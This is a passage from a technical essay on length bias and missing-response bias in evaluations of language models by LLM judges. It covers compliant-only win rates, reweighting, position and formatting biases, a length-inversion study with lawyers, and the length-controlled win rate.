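The drug raises survival from 40 to 60 percent and improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would live either way. Yet survivors average 700 points with the drug and 750 without it, so comparing them makes the drug appear to reduce quality of life. The averages cover different mixtures of patients, because many of the drug's survivors are frail people who would otherwise have died.

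The compliant-only comparison has the same structure, with compliance in place of survival and the judge's score in place of quality of life. A model that complies on difficult prompts adds difficult comparisons to its average.

Rubin also objects to giving death a quality-of-life score of 0, because this mixes a fact with a value judgment. If the four groups were equally large, the drug's average effect under that rule would be zero, even though the drug would still help patients who would survive with or without it. The same objection applies to forced loss, because scoring a 301-word response 0 is a judgment about how much one extra word matters. ICH similarly says that a score assigned for failure should reflect the actual lack of benefit to the patient.

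Assumptions that narrow the bounds are also risky. In Rubin's example, without further assumptions, the bounds on the drug's effect for patients who would live either way run from −200 to +200. Two standard assumptions, that the drug kills nobody who would otherwise live and that patients who would live either way are the healthiest, narrow the bounds to between −50 and 0. Neither assumption holds in the example, and the true effect, +200, falls outside the narrower bounds. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes that a model's missing responses resemble its compliant ones gets a more precise answer that could be just as wrong.

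### Prompts on which both models comply

In a drug trial, nobody can see which patients would have continued on either treatment. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* points out that assigning a person to this group therefore requires untestable assumptions. But two language models can both answer every prompt, so an evaluator can find the prompts on which both complied just by counting words.

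Restricting the comparison to these prompts corrects the error in the invented example. If the 20 long prompts on which B complied are typical of the long ones, A wins 78 of the 120 shared prompts (65 percent) and B wins 72 (60 percent), so A leads by the correct five points.

Comparing only the prompts on which both models complied shrinks the sample. GPT-4o complied on 61 percent of the AlpacaEval-LI prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 63 percent. If their violations were independent, both would have complied on 0.61 × 0.63, or about 38 percent, of the prompts. The published rates are also consistent with a larger or smaller share.

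| Prompts compared | Number | Margin of error for a win rate near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All prompts | 802 | ±3.5 points |
| Both comply, if violations overlap as much as possible | 489 | ±4.4 points |
| Both comply, if violations are independent | 308 | ±5.6 points |
| Both comply, if violations never overlap | 192 | ±7.1 points |

The compliant-only win rates of these two models differ by 6.3 points. With 308 shared prompts, the margin of error for this difference could be as large as 7.9 points, so the difference might be due to chance. The margin is likely smaller, because the two models probably tend to win and lose on the same prompts. They also probably share more than 308 prompts, since their violations tend to fall on the same ones, and that would reduce the margin further.

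If all seven models' violations were independent, only about 58 prompts would remain on which every model met the requested length, and the margin of error would be about 13 points. An evaluator can use a separate set of prompts for each pair of models, but then A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, each on different prompts. Restricting the comparison to prompts without violations works best for two finalists.

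The result also holds only for prompts on which both models comply. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites a criticism by Stensrud and Dukes that doctors choosing a treatment cannot observe groups defined by what would happen under both treatments. Similarly, customers choosing a model don't know whether both models would comply on next month's prompts, and they will have to deal with the violations of the model they buy.

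Some selection bias can remain even when models are compared on the same prompts, because a model may meet the requested length on a given prompt only when it happens to write a superficial answer.

### Reweighting and filling the gaps

A less wasteful remedy is to group the prompts by requested length and type of task, calculate each model's compliant-only win rate within each group, and average these with the same weights for every model:

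$$Q_{\text{est}} = \sum_{g}\frac{N_g}{N}\,c_g$$

Here N_g is the number of prompts in group g, and c_g is the model's compliant-only win rate in that group. For model B, the formula gives half of 65 plus half of 35, or 50 percent. B's 20 compliant long responses represent all 100 long prompts, so each counts five times, and a few unusual verdicts could noticeably shift the result.

Medical statisticians call the same idea inverse-probability weighting. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, applied it to the placebo patients whose survival had made adherence adjustment look hopeless. They argue that researchers can validly adjust for adherence. This requires measuring the characteristics that affect both adherence and survival. Rubin makes the related point that measurements taken before treatment can reveal which patients would survive.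 For a benchmark, useful measurements include the requested length, the task category and the usual length of other models' responses to the prompt.

Reweighting works if, within each group, compliance is unrelated to how well the model would have done. Statisticians call such data missing at random. If a model exceeds the limit precisely when it has little to say and pads its answer, the data are missing not at random, and no grouping by length will correct for it. More elaborate models do not remove this difficulty. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, mirt, a program that estimates ability from a table of test results, consistently returned no estimate when entries were missing not at random.

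The table compares the remedies on the first version of the invented example, in which A complies on every prompt. If both models had always complied, A would have won 55 percent and B 50 percent.

| Method | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced loss | 55 | 36 |
| Compliant-only win rate | 55 | 60 |
| Prompts on which both comply | 65 | 60 |
| Reweighting by group | 55 | 50 |
| Worst-case bounds | 55 | 36 to 76 |

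Reweighting recovers both numbers because the example has only two kinds of prompt and compliance is unrelated to quality within each. Real prompts will not fall into such clear groups. Comparing the models on shared prompts requires fewer assumptions and gives the correct difference between them, but not the correct score for each model.

Collecting more responses is usually better than correcting for missing ones. If GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each wrote three responses per prompt, and failures to meet the length limit were independent, both models would have at least one compliant response on about 716 of the 802 prompts instead of 308. The actual gain would be smaller, because a model that exceeds a limit once will often exceed it again on the same prompt. The evaluator should average the scores of all compliant responses to a prompt, since picking the best one would favor models with more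 compliant responses.

Extra attempts at a 200-word response take little compute, but they change what the evaluation measures. ICH similarly warns that preventing events that would normally occur in practice can make a trial less realistic. If customers will see only the first response, the violation rate should still come from the first attempt.

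## Testing whether the judge still rewards length

Requesting a specific length reduces the differences in length between responses but doesn't change how a judge responds to those differences. A judge that prefers longer responses will still prefer the longer of two that comply, so an evaluator needs to know how large the remaining differences are and how strongly they affect the judge's choices.

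### A smaller gap, the same preference

The difference in length between two compliant responses is the residual length gap. If P is the probability that the judge picks response A over response B, a simple model of the verdict is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,d$$

Here q is how much better A is on its merits, d is A's length minus B's in hundreds of words, and b is the judge's verbosity bias. The requested length restricts d but does not affect b.

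The table shows how a judge with b = 0.5, an invented value, would treat three pairs of responses. The last column covers the case where the shorter response is better and would win 60 percent of the time if both were equally long.

| Requested length | Lengths of the pair (words) | Gap (words) | Longer response wins if quality is equal | Better but shorter response wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
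| None | 500 and 200 | 300 | 81.8% | 25.1% |
| At most 300 words | 295 and 195 | 100 | 62.2% | 47.6% |
| 300 words ± 5% | 315 and 285 | 30 | 53.7% | 56.4% |

Under the cap, the better response still loses more often than it wins. Under the 5 percent tolerance, which allows a gap of at most 30 words, it keeps most of its advantage. A cap allows gaps much larger than 100 words.

A gap on a single prompt matters less than the average gap. If A is longer on half of the prompts and B on the other half, the errors roughly cancel. For win rates near 50 percent, the bias shifts A's win rate by about

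$$25\,b\,\bar{d}\ \text{points}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average gap in hundreds of words. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken responses, illustrates the difference. All of its judges significantly favoured the longer of two responses that people had rated as equal, yet their ranking of the tested models still correlated above 0.9 with the human one. The researchers explain that the bias mostly affected close pairs and did not favour any particular model.

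A judge can also favor shorter responses. In Soumik's padding test, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter response, which corresponds to a negative b. With such a judge, a model gains an advantage by stopping well short of the cap.

### How much lengths differ under a cap

Models can differ consistently in how much of the allowed length they use. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) told five small open models to answer questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum in under 50 words. The models' average response lengths over 11,528 questions were as follows.

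| Model | Mean length (words) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 |

All five average lengths are well under the limit, but the longest is 2.8 times the shortest. These gaps don't cancel out over many prompts, because the same models usually write the longer responses.

The gaps in length strongly affected one automatic metric, BERTScore precision, which measures how closely the words of a response match those of a human reply. The largest difference between two models fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 when Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for length, so the differences on this metric had mostly reflected length. Three LLM judges rated each response separately for relevance and faithfulness, and their ratings differed only slightly between models. A large spread in length therefore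 gives a biased judge more opportunity to err, but it doesn't prove that the judge did.

In the RECOM figures, Qwen and Llama differ by only 21 words, which would shift a win rate by less than 3 points if b were 0.5 per 100 words. But a reader will probably notice the difference between 12 and 33 words more than the difference between 279 and 300. When requested lengths vary a lot between prompts, the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths is probably a better choice for d than the difference in words.

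In AlpacaEval-LI, the length gap between a compliant response and its reference always has the same sign, because the reference is exactly at the limit. If b is 0.5 and each model's compliant responses average 25 words shorter than their references, each model would lose about 3 points. A model can still pad its responses up to the limit, although Yuan and colleagues say their approach can compare models "without length bias".

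The paper's results offer a rough test of whether the judge still rewards length within the limit. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct with LIFT instead of ordinary DPO reduced violations but also made the responses longer, from 143 to 161 words on average. If the judge had strongly rewarded length, the compliant-only win rate should have risen, but it was 27.0 percent with DPO and 26.4 percent with LIFT. On MT-Bench-LI, where the average length rose from 142 to 157 words, dividing out the violations gives 25.4 percent for DPO and 29.5 percent for LIFT, an increase well within the margin of error of about 9 points. Neither result suggests a strong bias toward longer responses within the limit, though LIFT may also have changed the quality of the responses.

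### What happened when researchers reversed the lengths

A more direct way to measure the effect of length is to reverse which of two responses is longer. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this using legal documents and having practising lawyers judge them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level required that level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. Lawyers then compared documents from different levels and picked the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. But the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers' verdicts alone therefore could not show whether they had responded to quality or length.

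To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with a new version of the weaker document. They prepared each pair as follows:

1. They kept the excellent document unchanged.
2. They calculated a target length for the weaker document, $T = 2w_E - w_B$, where $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the original lengths of the excellent and weaker documents. This reverses the gap exactly. If the excellent document has 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the target is 2,100.
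3. They had the same model write the weaker document again with the same settings, adding a request for about T words, and told it not to mention the length.
4. They accepted the first complete document that was within 5 percent of T and longer than the excellent one.
5. If a document missed, they multiplied the requested number by T divided by the length it had come out at, and tried again. A document of 1,800 words in the example would raise the next request from 2,100 to 2,450. No single correction could shrink the request by more than 20 percent or raise it by more than 25 percent.

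The lawyers saw the two documents in random order. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

| Excellent document compared with | Judgments | Win rate before | Win rate after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

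Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and everything else, Q. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the drop is then L, and the average of the two win rates, minus 50 percent, is Q.

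| | Estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original advantage over 50% | 20.3 | – |
| Associated with length (L) | 13.3 | 5.7 to 20.5 |
| Everything else (Q) | 7.0 | 0.7 to 13.2 |

At equal length, the excellent documents would win about 57 percent of the time. Length is associated with about two thirds of their original advantage, with an interval of 44 to 94 percent. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for similarities among judgments of the same task, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

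Yang and colleagues warn that L is not a measure of length bias. A longer document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a document to hit a word count may change more than its length. If the extra space let the weaker document cover an issue it had left out, L includes a real improvement and is too large. If the model filled the space with repetition, the new version was worse than the old one apart from its length, and L is too small.

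The result still gives evaluators a good reason to hold length constant. Comparing these documents at their natural lengths largely meant comparing how much each one said, whether the lawyers rewarded the extra words themselves or the analysis they contained.

### Whether the size of the gap matters

Under the simple model, halving the gap halves the effect. But in the original JudgmentBench comparisons, the lawyers did not favour the longer, better document more often when the gap was larger.

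| Gap between the two documents (words) | Better document wins |
| --- | --- |
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. If LLM judges behave the same way, a tighter requested length will help less than the formula predicts. For example, a judge that gives the longer response a fixed bonus would add the same amount for a 30-word gap as for a 300-word one.

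Some length gaps must be too small to affect a judge, but these data don't show how small. Even the group with the smallest gaps includes differences of over 300 words, which is more than many AlpacaEval-LI responses contain in total. The evaluator therefore has to check small gaps directly instead of assuming they are harmless.

### What to tell the judge

In AlpacaEval-LI, only the tested model is given the length limit. The judge therefore cannot count compliance a second time, but it still has to guess how long the response should be. If the limit is 60 words, the judge may mark down a good 50-word response for being brief and prefer a 60-word one as more thorough.

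Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its responses using feedback from a judge that could not see the task's requirements. The share of requirements the model met fell from 84 to 70 percent. When they told the model to revise without giving it feedback, the share was 87 percent. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the attached constraints lowered the share nearly as much as feedback from a judge that saw neither. The judge in AlpacaEval-LI is in a similar position to the one that saw only the request.

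The comparison is limited because nobody rewrites an AlpacaEval-LI response to get a better verdict from the judge. The risk is greater when developers use the verdicts for training. But another experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports showing the judge the requirements even when its verdicts are used only for evaluation. Stating the requirements reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other information the researchers added.

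If the judge does see the length limit, it should not have to enforce it. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models score one another's work, five judges rated the same text partly on its length. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the highest word count, about 120, and found the text comparable in length to the reference texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the lowest, 79, and marked the text down as noticeably shorter.

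Evidence on other kinds of constraint is mixed. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people check whether responses followed each part of an instruction, then gave the same task to LLM judges. They scored the judges with F1, which is 1 when a judge finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 0.909 for constraints that a response followed but only 0.681 for violations. People scored 0.923 and 0.744. Most other judges did much worse on violations, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.335.

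*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following over long conversations, reports that judges are reliable when asked about one constraint at a time. Its test used responses that a model had written specifically to satisfy or violate the constraint. Such violations are probably easier to spot than a 308-word response that breaks a 300-word limit. A program can count words, so there is no reason to rely on a judge to check length.

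Another option is to tell the judge to ignore length. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in LIFEBench, where GPT-4o scored responses from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, and breadth and depth. They told GPT-4o that it need not consider whether a response met the requested length. The scores still rose with a response's actual length, and the correlation was above 0.6 for 10 of the 20 models.

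GPT-4o may have followed the instruction and still favored longer responses, because the instruction excused responses for missing the requested length but did not forbid a preference for longer ones. One of the five criteria rewarded providing a lot of information, and the requested lengths ran from 16 words, which is too short for much depth, to 8,192. Zhang and colleagues attribute the correlation to richer content, and they avoid comparing a model's short responses with its long ones. The result shows that telling the judge to excuse a missed length is not enough to make scores independent of length.

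The most sensible arrangement seems to be to show the judge the complete prompt, including the limit, and add an instruction such as this:

```
A program has confirmed that both responses meet the requested length.
Do not count words, and do not treat a response as better or worse
because it is longer or shorter. Choose the response that would be
more useful to someone who asked for this length.
```

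The last sentence lets the judge credit useful content in a longer response. An evaluator should run the judge with and without this instruction on a few hundred pairs and keep the instruction only if it makes the verdicts depend less on the length gap. Either way, the evaluator has to use the same wording for every model.

### Biases that remain at equal length

Two responses of exactly 200 words can still differ in ways that sway a judge without making either response more useful.

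Formatting is the best-documented example. Soumik gave judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. The bias score works as in the padding test, and a positive value means the judge favoured markdown.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the padded response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
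| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would look like a safe judge in a test of length alone, but it strongly preferred markdown. People showed little such preference. On a small sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time.

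A stated length may even make formatting more important. If the word counter ignores bullets and asterisks, as it should, a model can add them without increasing its word count. The evaluator can remove the formatting from both responses before judging if users will read plain text. Otherwise, removing it would hide part of what users see, so it is better to ask for the same format in every prompt.

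Apparent density is harder to control. Under a cap, a model can name ten points in 200 words or explain three of them properly, and the longer list may look more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied this in judges that compare answers about images. The judges were right more than 65 percent of the time on a set in which the more informative-looking answer was misleading in 32 percent of the pairs. When the researchers balanced the set so that this answer was misleading in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently relied on how informative an answer looked and made too little use of the image. A text-only judge can make the same mistake if it favors an answer that looks informative without checking the claims.

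*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes such a case. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on software and general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max, acting as the judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A length cap would have removed most of the background, but a short response can also give relevant-sounding facts without answering the question.

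A careful tone can likewise hide a mistake, though the evidence here is a single example from Kumar and colleagues. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had found did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the response found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but identified the error when the researchers also showed it the passages.

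The evaluator can test for these biases with pairs of equally long responses that differ in only one respect, such as bullets versus prose, or confident versus hedged wording of the same claims. As with padded responses, a fair judge should call most of these pairs ties.

### Presenting each pair in both orders

The evaluator should remove any effect of presentation order before testing for an effect of length. Some judges favour either the first or the second response because of its position. If the tested model's response is always shorter and always appears second, as could happen with AlpacaEval-LI's references, a preference for the first response can't be distinguished from a preference for the longer one.

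Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first response 50 percent of the time. The actual rate differed from 50 percent by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so rerunning a judge with the responses in the same order would not have revealed the bias.

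Soumik found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that test used two identical responses, which a judge can easily call a tie. Position probably matters more when the responses differ and the choice is close. It certainly matters in creative writing. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of stories and other creative texts, Kimi K2.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.6 percent of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0 percent and GPT-4o mini on 78.7 percent.

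The remedy is to have the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order. The evaluator keeps the result if the two verdicts match and otherwise counts the pair as a tie. If the verdicts differ on most pairs, most results will be ties, and the win rates will be of little use for comparing the models.

### Plotting wins against the gap

The next check uses verdicts the evaluator already has. After removing all violations, the evaluator groups the remaining comparisons by residual length gap and computes the model's win rate in each group. The table shows invented results for a model with 700 compliant responses under a 300-word cap, judged against references that another model wrote to the same limit.

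| Tested response compared with the reference | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 100 words shorter | 140 | 59 | 42% |
| 10 to 50 words shorter | 210 | 99 | 47% |
| Within 10 words | 140 | 70 | 50% |
| 10 to 50 words longer | 140 | 76 | 54% |
| 50 to 100 words longer | 70 | 41 | 59% |
| All | 700 | 345 | 49% |

The win rate rises steadily with the length gap. Fitting the logistic model to the middle of each group gives b = 0.45 per 100 words, with a margin of error of about 0.33. At equal length, the model would win about 50.5 percent of its comparisons instead of 49.3. The bias appears substantial within groups, but it lowers the model's overall win rate by only about 1.2 points because its responses are just 10 words shorter on average. That difference could change the order of two models that are a point apart, but it would not matter in a comparison with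 a model that wins 60 percent of the time.

When testing several models, the evaluator should fit one regression with a separate q for each model and a shared b. Otherwise, a strong model that happens to write more will make length look more influential than it is.

A curve can also show whether the effect depends on the size of the gap. If the win rate jumps as soon as the tested response becomes the longer one and then stays flat, the judge is probably responding to direction. The evaluator can add a term for this to the regression:

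$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = q + a\,\text{sign}(d) + b\,d$$

where sign(d) is 1 if the tested response is longer, −1 if it is shorter and 0 if the lengths are equal. A large a means that making the gap smaller will not help much until the judge can no longer tell which response is longer.

When the requested length is strict, b becomes difficult to estimate. For win rates near 50 percent, the standard error of b is about

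$$\frac{2}{\sigma_d\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the gaps in hundreds of words. In the invented example, the gaps have a standard deviation of 45 words. If a tighter tolerance reduced it to 15 words, the margin of error for b would grow to about 1.0. The test could then miss a strong preference for length, though such small gaps also give that preference less chance to affect the win rate. To learn about the judge itself, the evaluator needs some pairs with larger gaps.

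### Separating length from content

Even a precise estimate of b from real responses can reflect differences in quality as well as verbosity bias. A 290-word response may beat a 210-word one because it answers a part of the question that the other left out, and b then includes the effect of a real improvement. If a model pads its responses when it has little to say, the longer responses may be worse, and b can understate the bias.

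Padded pairs can help show whether the slope comes from bias or from better content. The evaluator has a model expand compliant responses of about 200 words to about 290 without adding information, then asks the judge to compare the two versions. Soumik's pairs differed in length by more than most compliant pairs will, so the test should use gaps like those in the actual comparison. If the judge prefers the padded versions about as strongly as the regression predicts, the slope is mostly bias. If it rates the versions as tied or prefers the originals, the slope among real responses probably comes from better content.

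An evaluator can also adapt the length inversion from JudgmentBench. Model A writes 200-word responses and model B writes 300-word responses, then they swap lengths. If A wins 40 percent of comparisons when its responses are shorter and 62 percent when they are longer, the symmetric decomposition attributes 11 points to length and gives A a 51 percent win rate at equal length. Both models write each length from scratch, so neither has to stretch or cut an existing response. The 11 points still combine the judge's bias toward longer responses with the value of the extra 100 words of content.

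### Tightening the requested length

The evaluator can test directly whether the length gap affects the ranking by repeating a sample of the prompts with a narrower range, for example 285 to 300 words instead of at most 300, and judging the new responses in the same way.

Suppose A beats B 56 percent of the time under the cap and is 60 words longer on average. If b is 0.5, A should win only about 48.5 percent of the time once the two are nearly equal in length, which reverses the ranking. If A still wins about 56 percent, its lead did not depend on length. Selecting only the pairs that happened to be similar in length would take less work, but it would change which prompts are included in the comparison.

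The evaluator should check the violation rate again, because more responses will miss a narrower range. A model may also write worse when it has to hit a precise length, which the story-writing benchmark's creator suspected of o1 and o3-mini. If only one model's win rate changes, the evaluator can read some of its responses to see whether the narrower range made them awkward.

### Comparing the judge with people

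Human verdicts help show whether a judge favors longer responses more than its users do. *AudioJudge* took pairs that people had rated as ties, in which one response was at least five tokens longer, and counted how often the judge preferred the longer one. A judge without the bias should pick the longer response about half the time. Only about 20 percent of the data were ties, however. At that rate, 200 human comparisons would yield about 40 usable pairs, and the share of longer responses the judge picks would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

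*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* describes a measure that uses the other pairs. It divides them according to whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, and compares the judge's accuracy in the two groups:

$$LB = \text{Accuracy}_{\text{longer preferred}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{shorter preferred}}$$

Suppose people preferred the longer response in 100 compliant pairs and the shorter in another 100, and the judge agreed with them on 82 of the first group and 68 of the second. LB is then +14 points. The judge picked the longer response in 114 of the 200 pairs, while people picked it in 100. With this many pairs, LB has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the judge probably favours length, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

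Human judges also have a length bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models that hold spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 17.3 percent in LLM judges and 12.9 percent in human judges. Comparing the judge with people would therefore reveal only the difference between their biases. People also disagree with one another. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore collect several human verdicts per pair, show the reviewers the same requested length and instructions as the judge, and include some padded pairs to check whether the reviewers also favor padding.

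If the judge fails these checks, replacing it is usually the easiest remedy, because padding affects some judges' scores much more than others'. Another judge can score the responses already collected. The replacement needs the same checks, including the one for formatting, since a judge that doesn't reward padding may still reward bullet points.

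## Choosing between a stated length and statistical adjustment

An evaluator can also leave the prompts unchanged, let the models respond at any length, and remove the effect of length from the verdicts afterwards. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues developed for AlpacaEval. It takes almost no extra work once the verdicts exist, so stating a length is worthwhile only if it provides information that the adjustment can't.

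### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction x from three terms:

$$P = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here m is the tested model and b is the model that wrote the reference. The model term is the tested model's general advantage. In the length term, σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length is linked to winning for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of 600 words counts for little more than one of 300. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others.

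The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities when the length term is set to zero for every instruction. The table shows three prompts from an invented benchmark with a model term of −0.2, φ = 0.9 and σ = 150 words.

| Tested response compared with the reference | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win | Predicted win without the length term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
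| 300 words longer | +0.87 | +0.40 | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| 150 words longer | +0.69 | 0 | 61.9% | 45.0% |
| 75 words shorter | −0.42 | −0.40 | 26.6% | 35.4% |
| Average | | | 54.3% | 45.1% |

The adjustment lowers the first two predictions and raises the third, where the tested response was shorter, so the model goes from slightly ahead of the reference to slightly behind it.

The length-controlled win rate keeps the symmetry of the raw win rate but is much less sensitive to length. When the November 2023 GPT-4 was asked to be concise or detailed, its length-controlled score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, less than a quarter of the range of its raw score. Across 38 models, the length-controlled score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.94 for the raw score. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance.

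### What setting the term to zero assumes

Removing the length term makes sense if the judge rewarded length for its own sake. But a longer response often contains more content, and φ combines the effect of that content with the effect of length itself. If the 300 extra words in the first row answered part of the question that the reference had missed, the drop from 74 to 55 percent removes credit the model earned.

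*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own output, suggests that adjusting for length alone can remove a preference that judges share with people, as if it were an error. Its judges gave longer texts higher ratings, but the association practically disappeared once the regression also included human ratings of the same texts. In those data, the judges apparently favoured longer texts about as much as people did. People can also be biased towards length, so the result doesn't prove that the longer texts deserved their ratings.

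Statistical adjustment also predicts the verdict on a pair of equal-length responses that nobody wrote. That prediction is doubtful unless many of the judged pairs are close in length. In Yang and colleagues' legal documents, the better version was almost always longer, so a regression on those verdicts could hardly have separated the effect of length from that of quality.

Finally, a developer can exploit the statistical adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The truncated responses lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their shortness, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9 percent while the raw win rate was 3.7 percent. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate. If the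 prompts had stated a length range, the truncated responses would have counted as violations of it.

### Does a changing score show gaming?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the length-controlled win rate can still be manipulated. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow length instructions, asked it for responses of different lengths, and calculated its length-controlled AlpacaEval score each time. The score ranged from 23 to 29 percent.

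Dubois and colleagues call a metric gameable if asking for more or less text changes it significantly, and by that definition Yuan and colleagues are right. However, most of the range lies below the 26.5 percent that the same model scored with no length instruction, so a developer who chose the best length would have gained only about 2.5 points. The highest of several scores is also partly luck, since a single score near 26 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points.

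The rest of the range may reflect real differences in quality. A model with very little room has to leave out useful material, and setting the length term to zero doesn't put that material back, so a lower score for those responses would be correct. We should expect some movement if the score is meant to measure how good the responses are, but any movement is an error if it is meant to measure the model's underlying ability, because the model stayed the same.

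In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the content changed along with the length, so it can't separate these explanations. A padding test could separate them. The evaluator would lengthen a model's responses without adding information and recalculate the length-controlled score. If the score rises, a developer can game the metric with padding alone.

A stated length doesn't make the win rate independent of length either, because a model may do well at 100 words and badly at 300. But with a stated length, the evaluator chooses the length and gives every model the same one, so a developer can't raise the score by picking a favourable length.

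### One model at five lengths

Hu and colleagues provide a second test with the five sets of GPT-4 responses they generated for AdapAlpaca. The sets' raw win rates ranged from about 21 to 71 percent. The table gives their length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's default responses.

| Requested length (words) | Mean difference from the reference (words) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
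| 0–200 | −218 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | −9 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | +177 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | +345 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | +550 | 36.2 |

The adjustment shrinks the range across the first four rows from 50 points to about 10. The remaining rise could be leftover bias or the value of the extra content.

From the fourth set to the fifth, shown in the last row, the raw win rate fell by only 4 points, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 18. Hu and colleagues suspect that very long responses lose consistency. That would lower both win rates, but it doesn't explain why the length-controlled one fell so much further.

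The large length difference probably contributed. Suppose the differences average 550 words with a standard deviation of 150. For about 95 percent of the responses, the tanh in the length term is between 0.93 and 1, so the term is almost the same for every prompt and the regression can barely separate it from the model term. A model term of 0.7 with φ = 0 predicts a raw win rate of 67 percent, and so does a model term of −0.6 with φ = 1.3. The length-controlled win rate is 67 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second. Which of the two fits better depends mostly on the few responses that were close to the reference in length.

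An evaluator should check how much the models' responses differ in length before trusting a length-adjusted score. If one model's responses are nearly always much longer, the data contain little evidence about how it would do at equal length, and the evaluator needs new responses written to the same requested length.

### Comparing both methods with human verdicts

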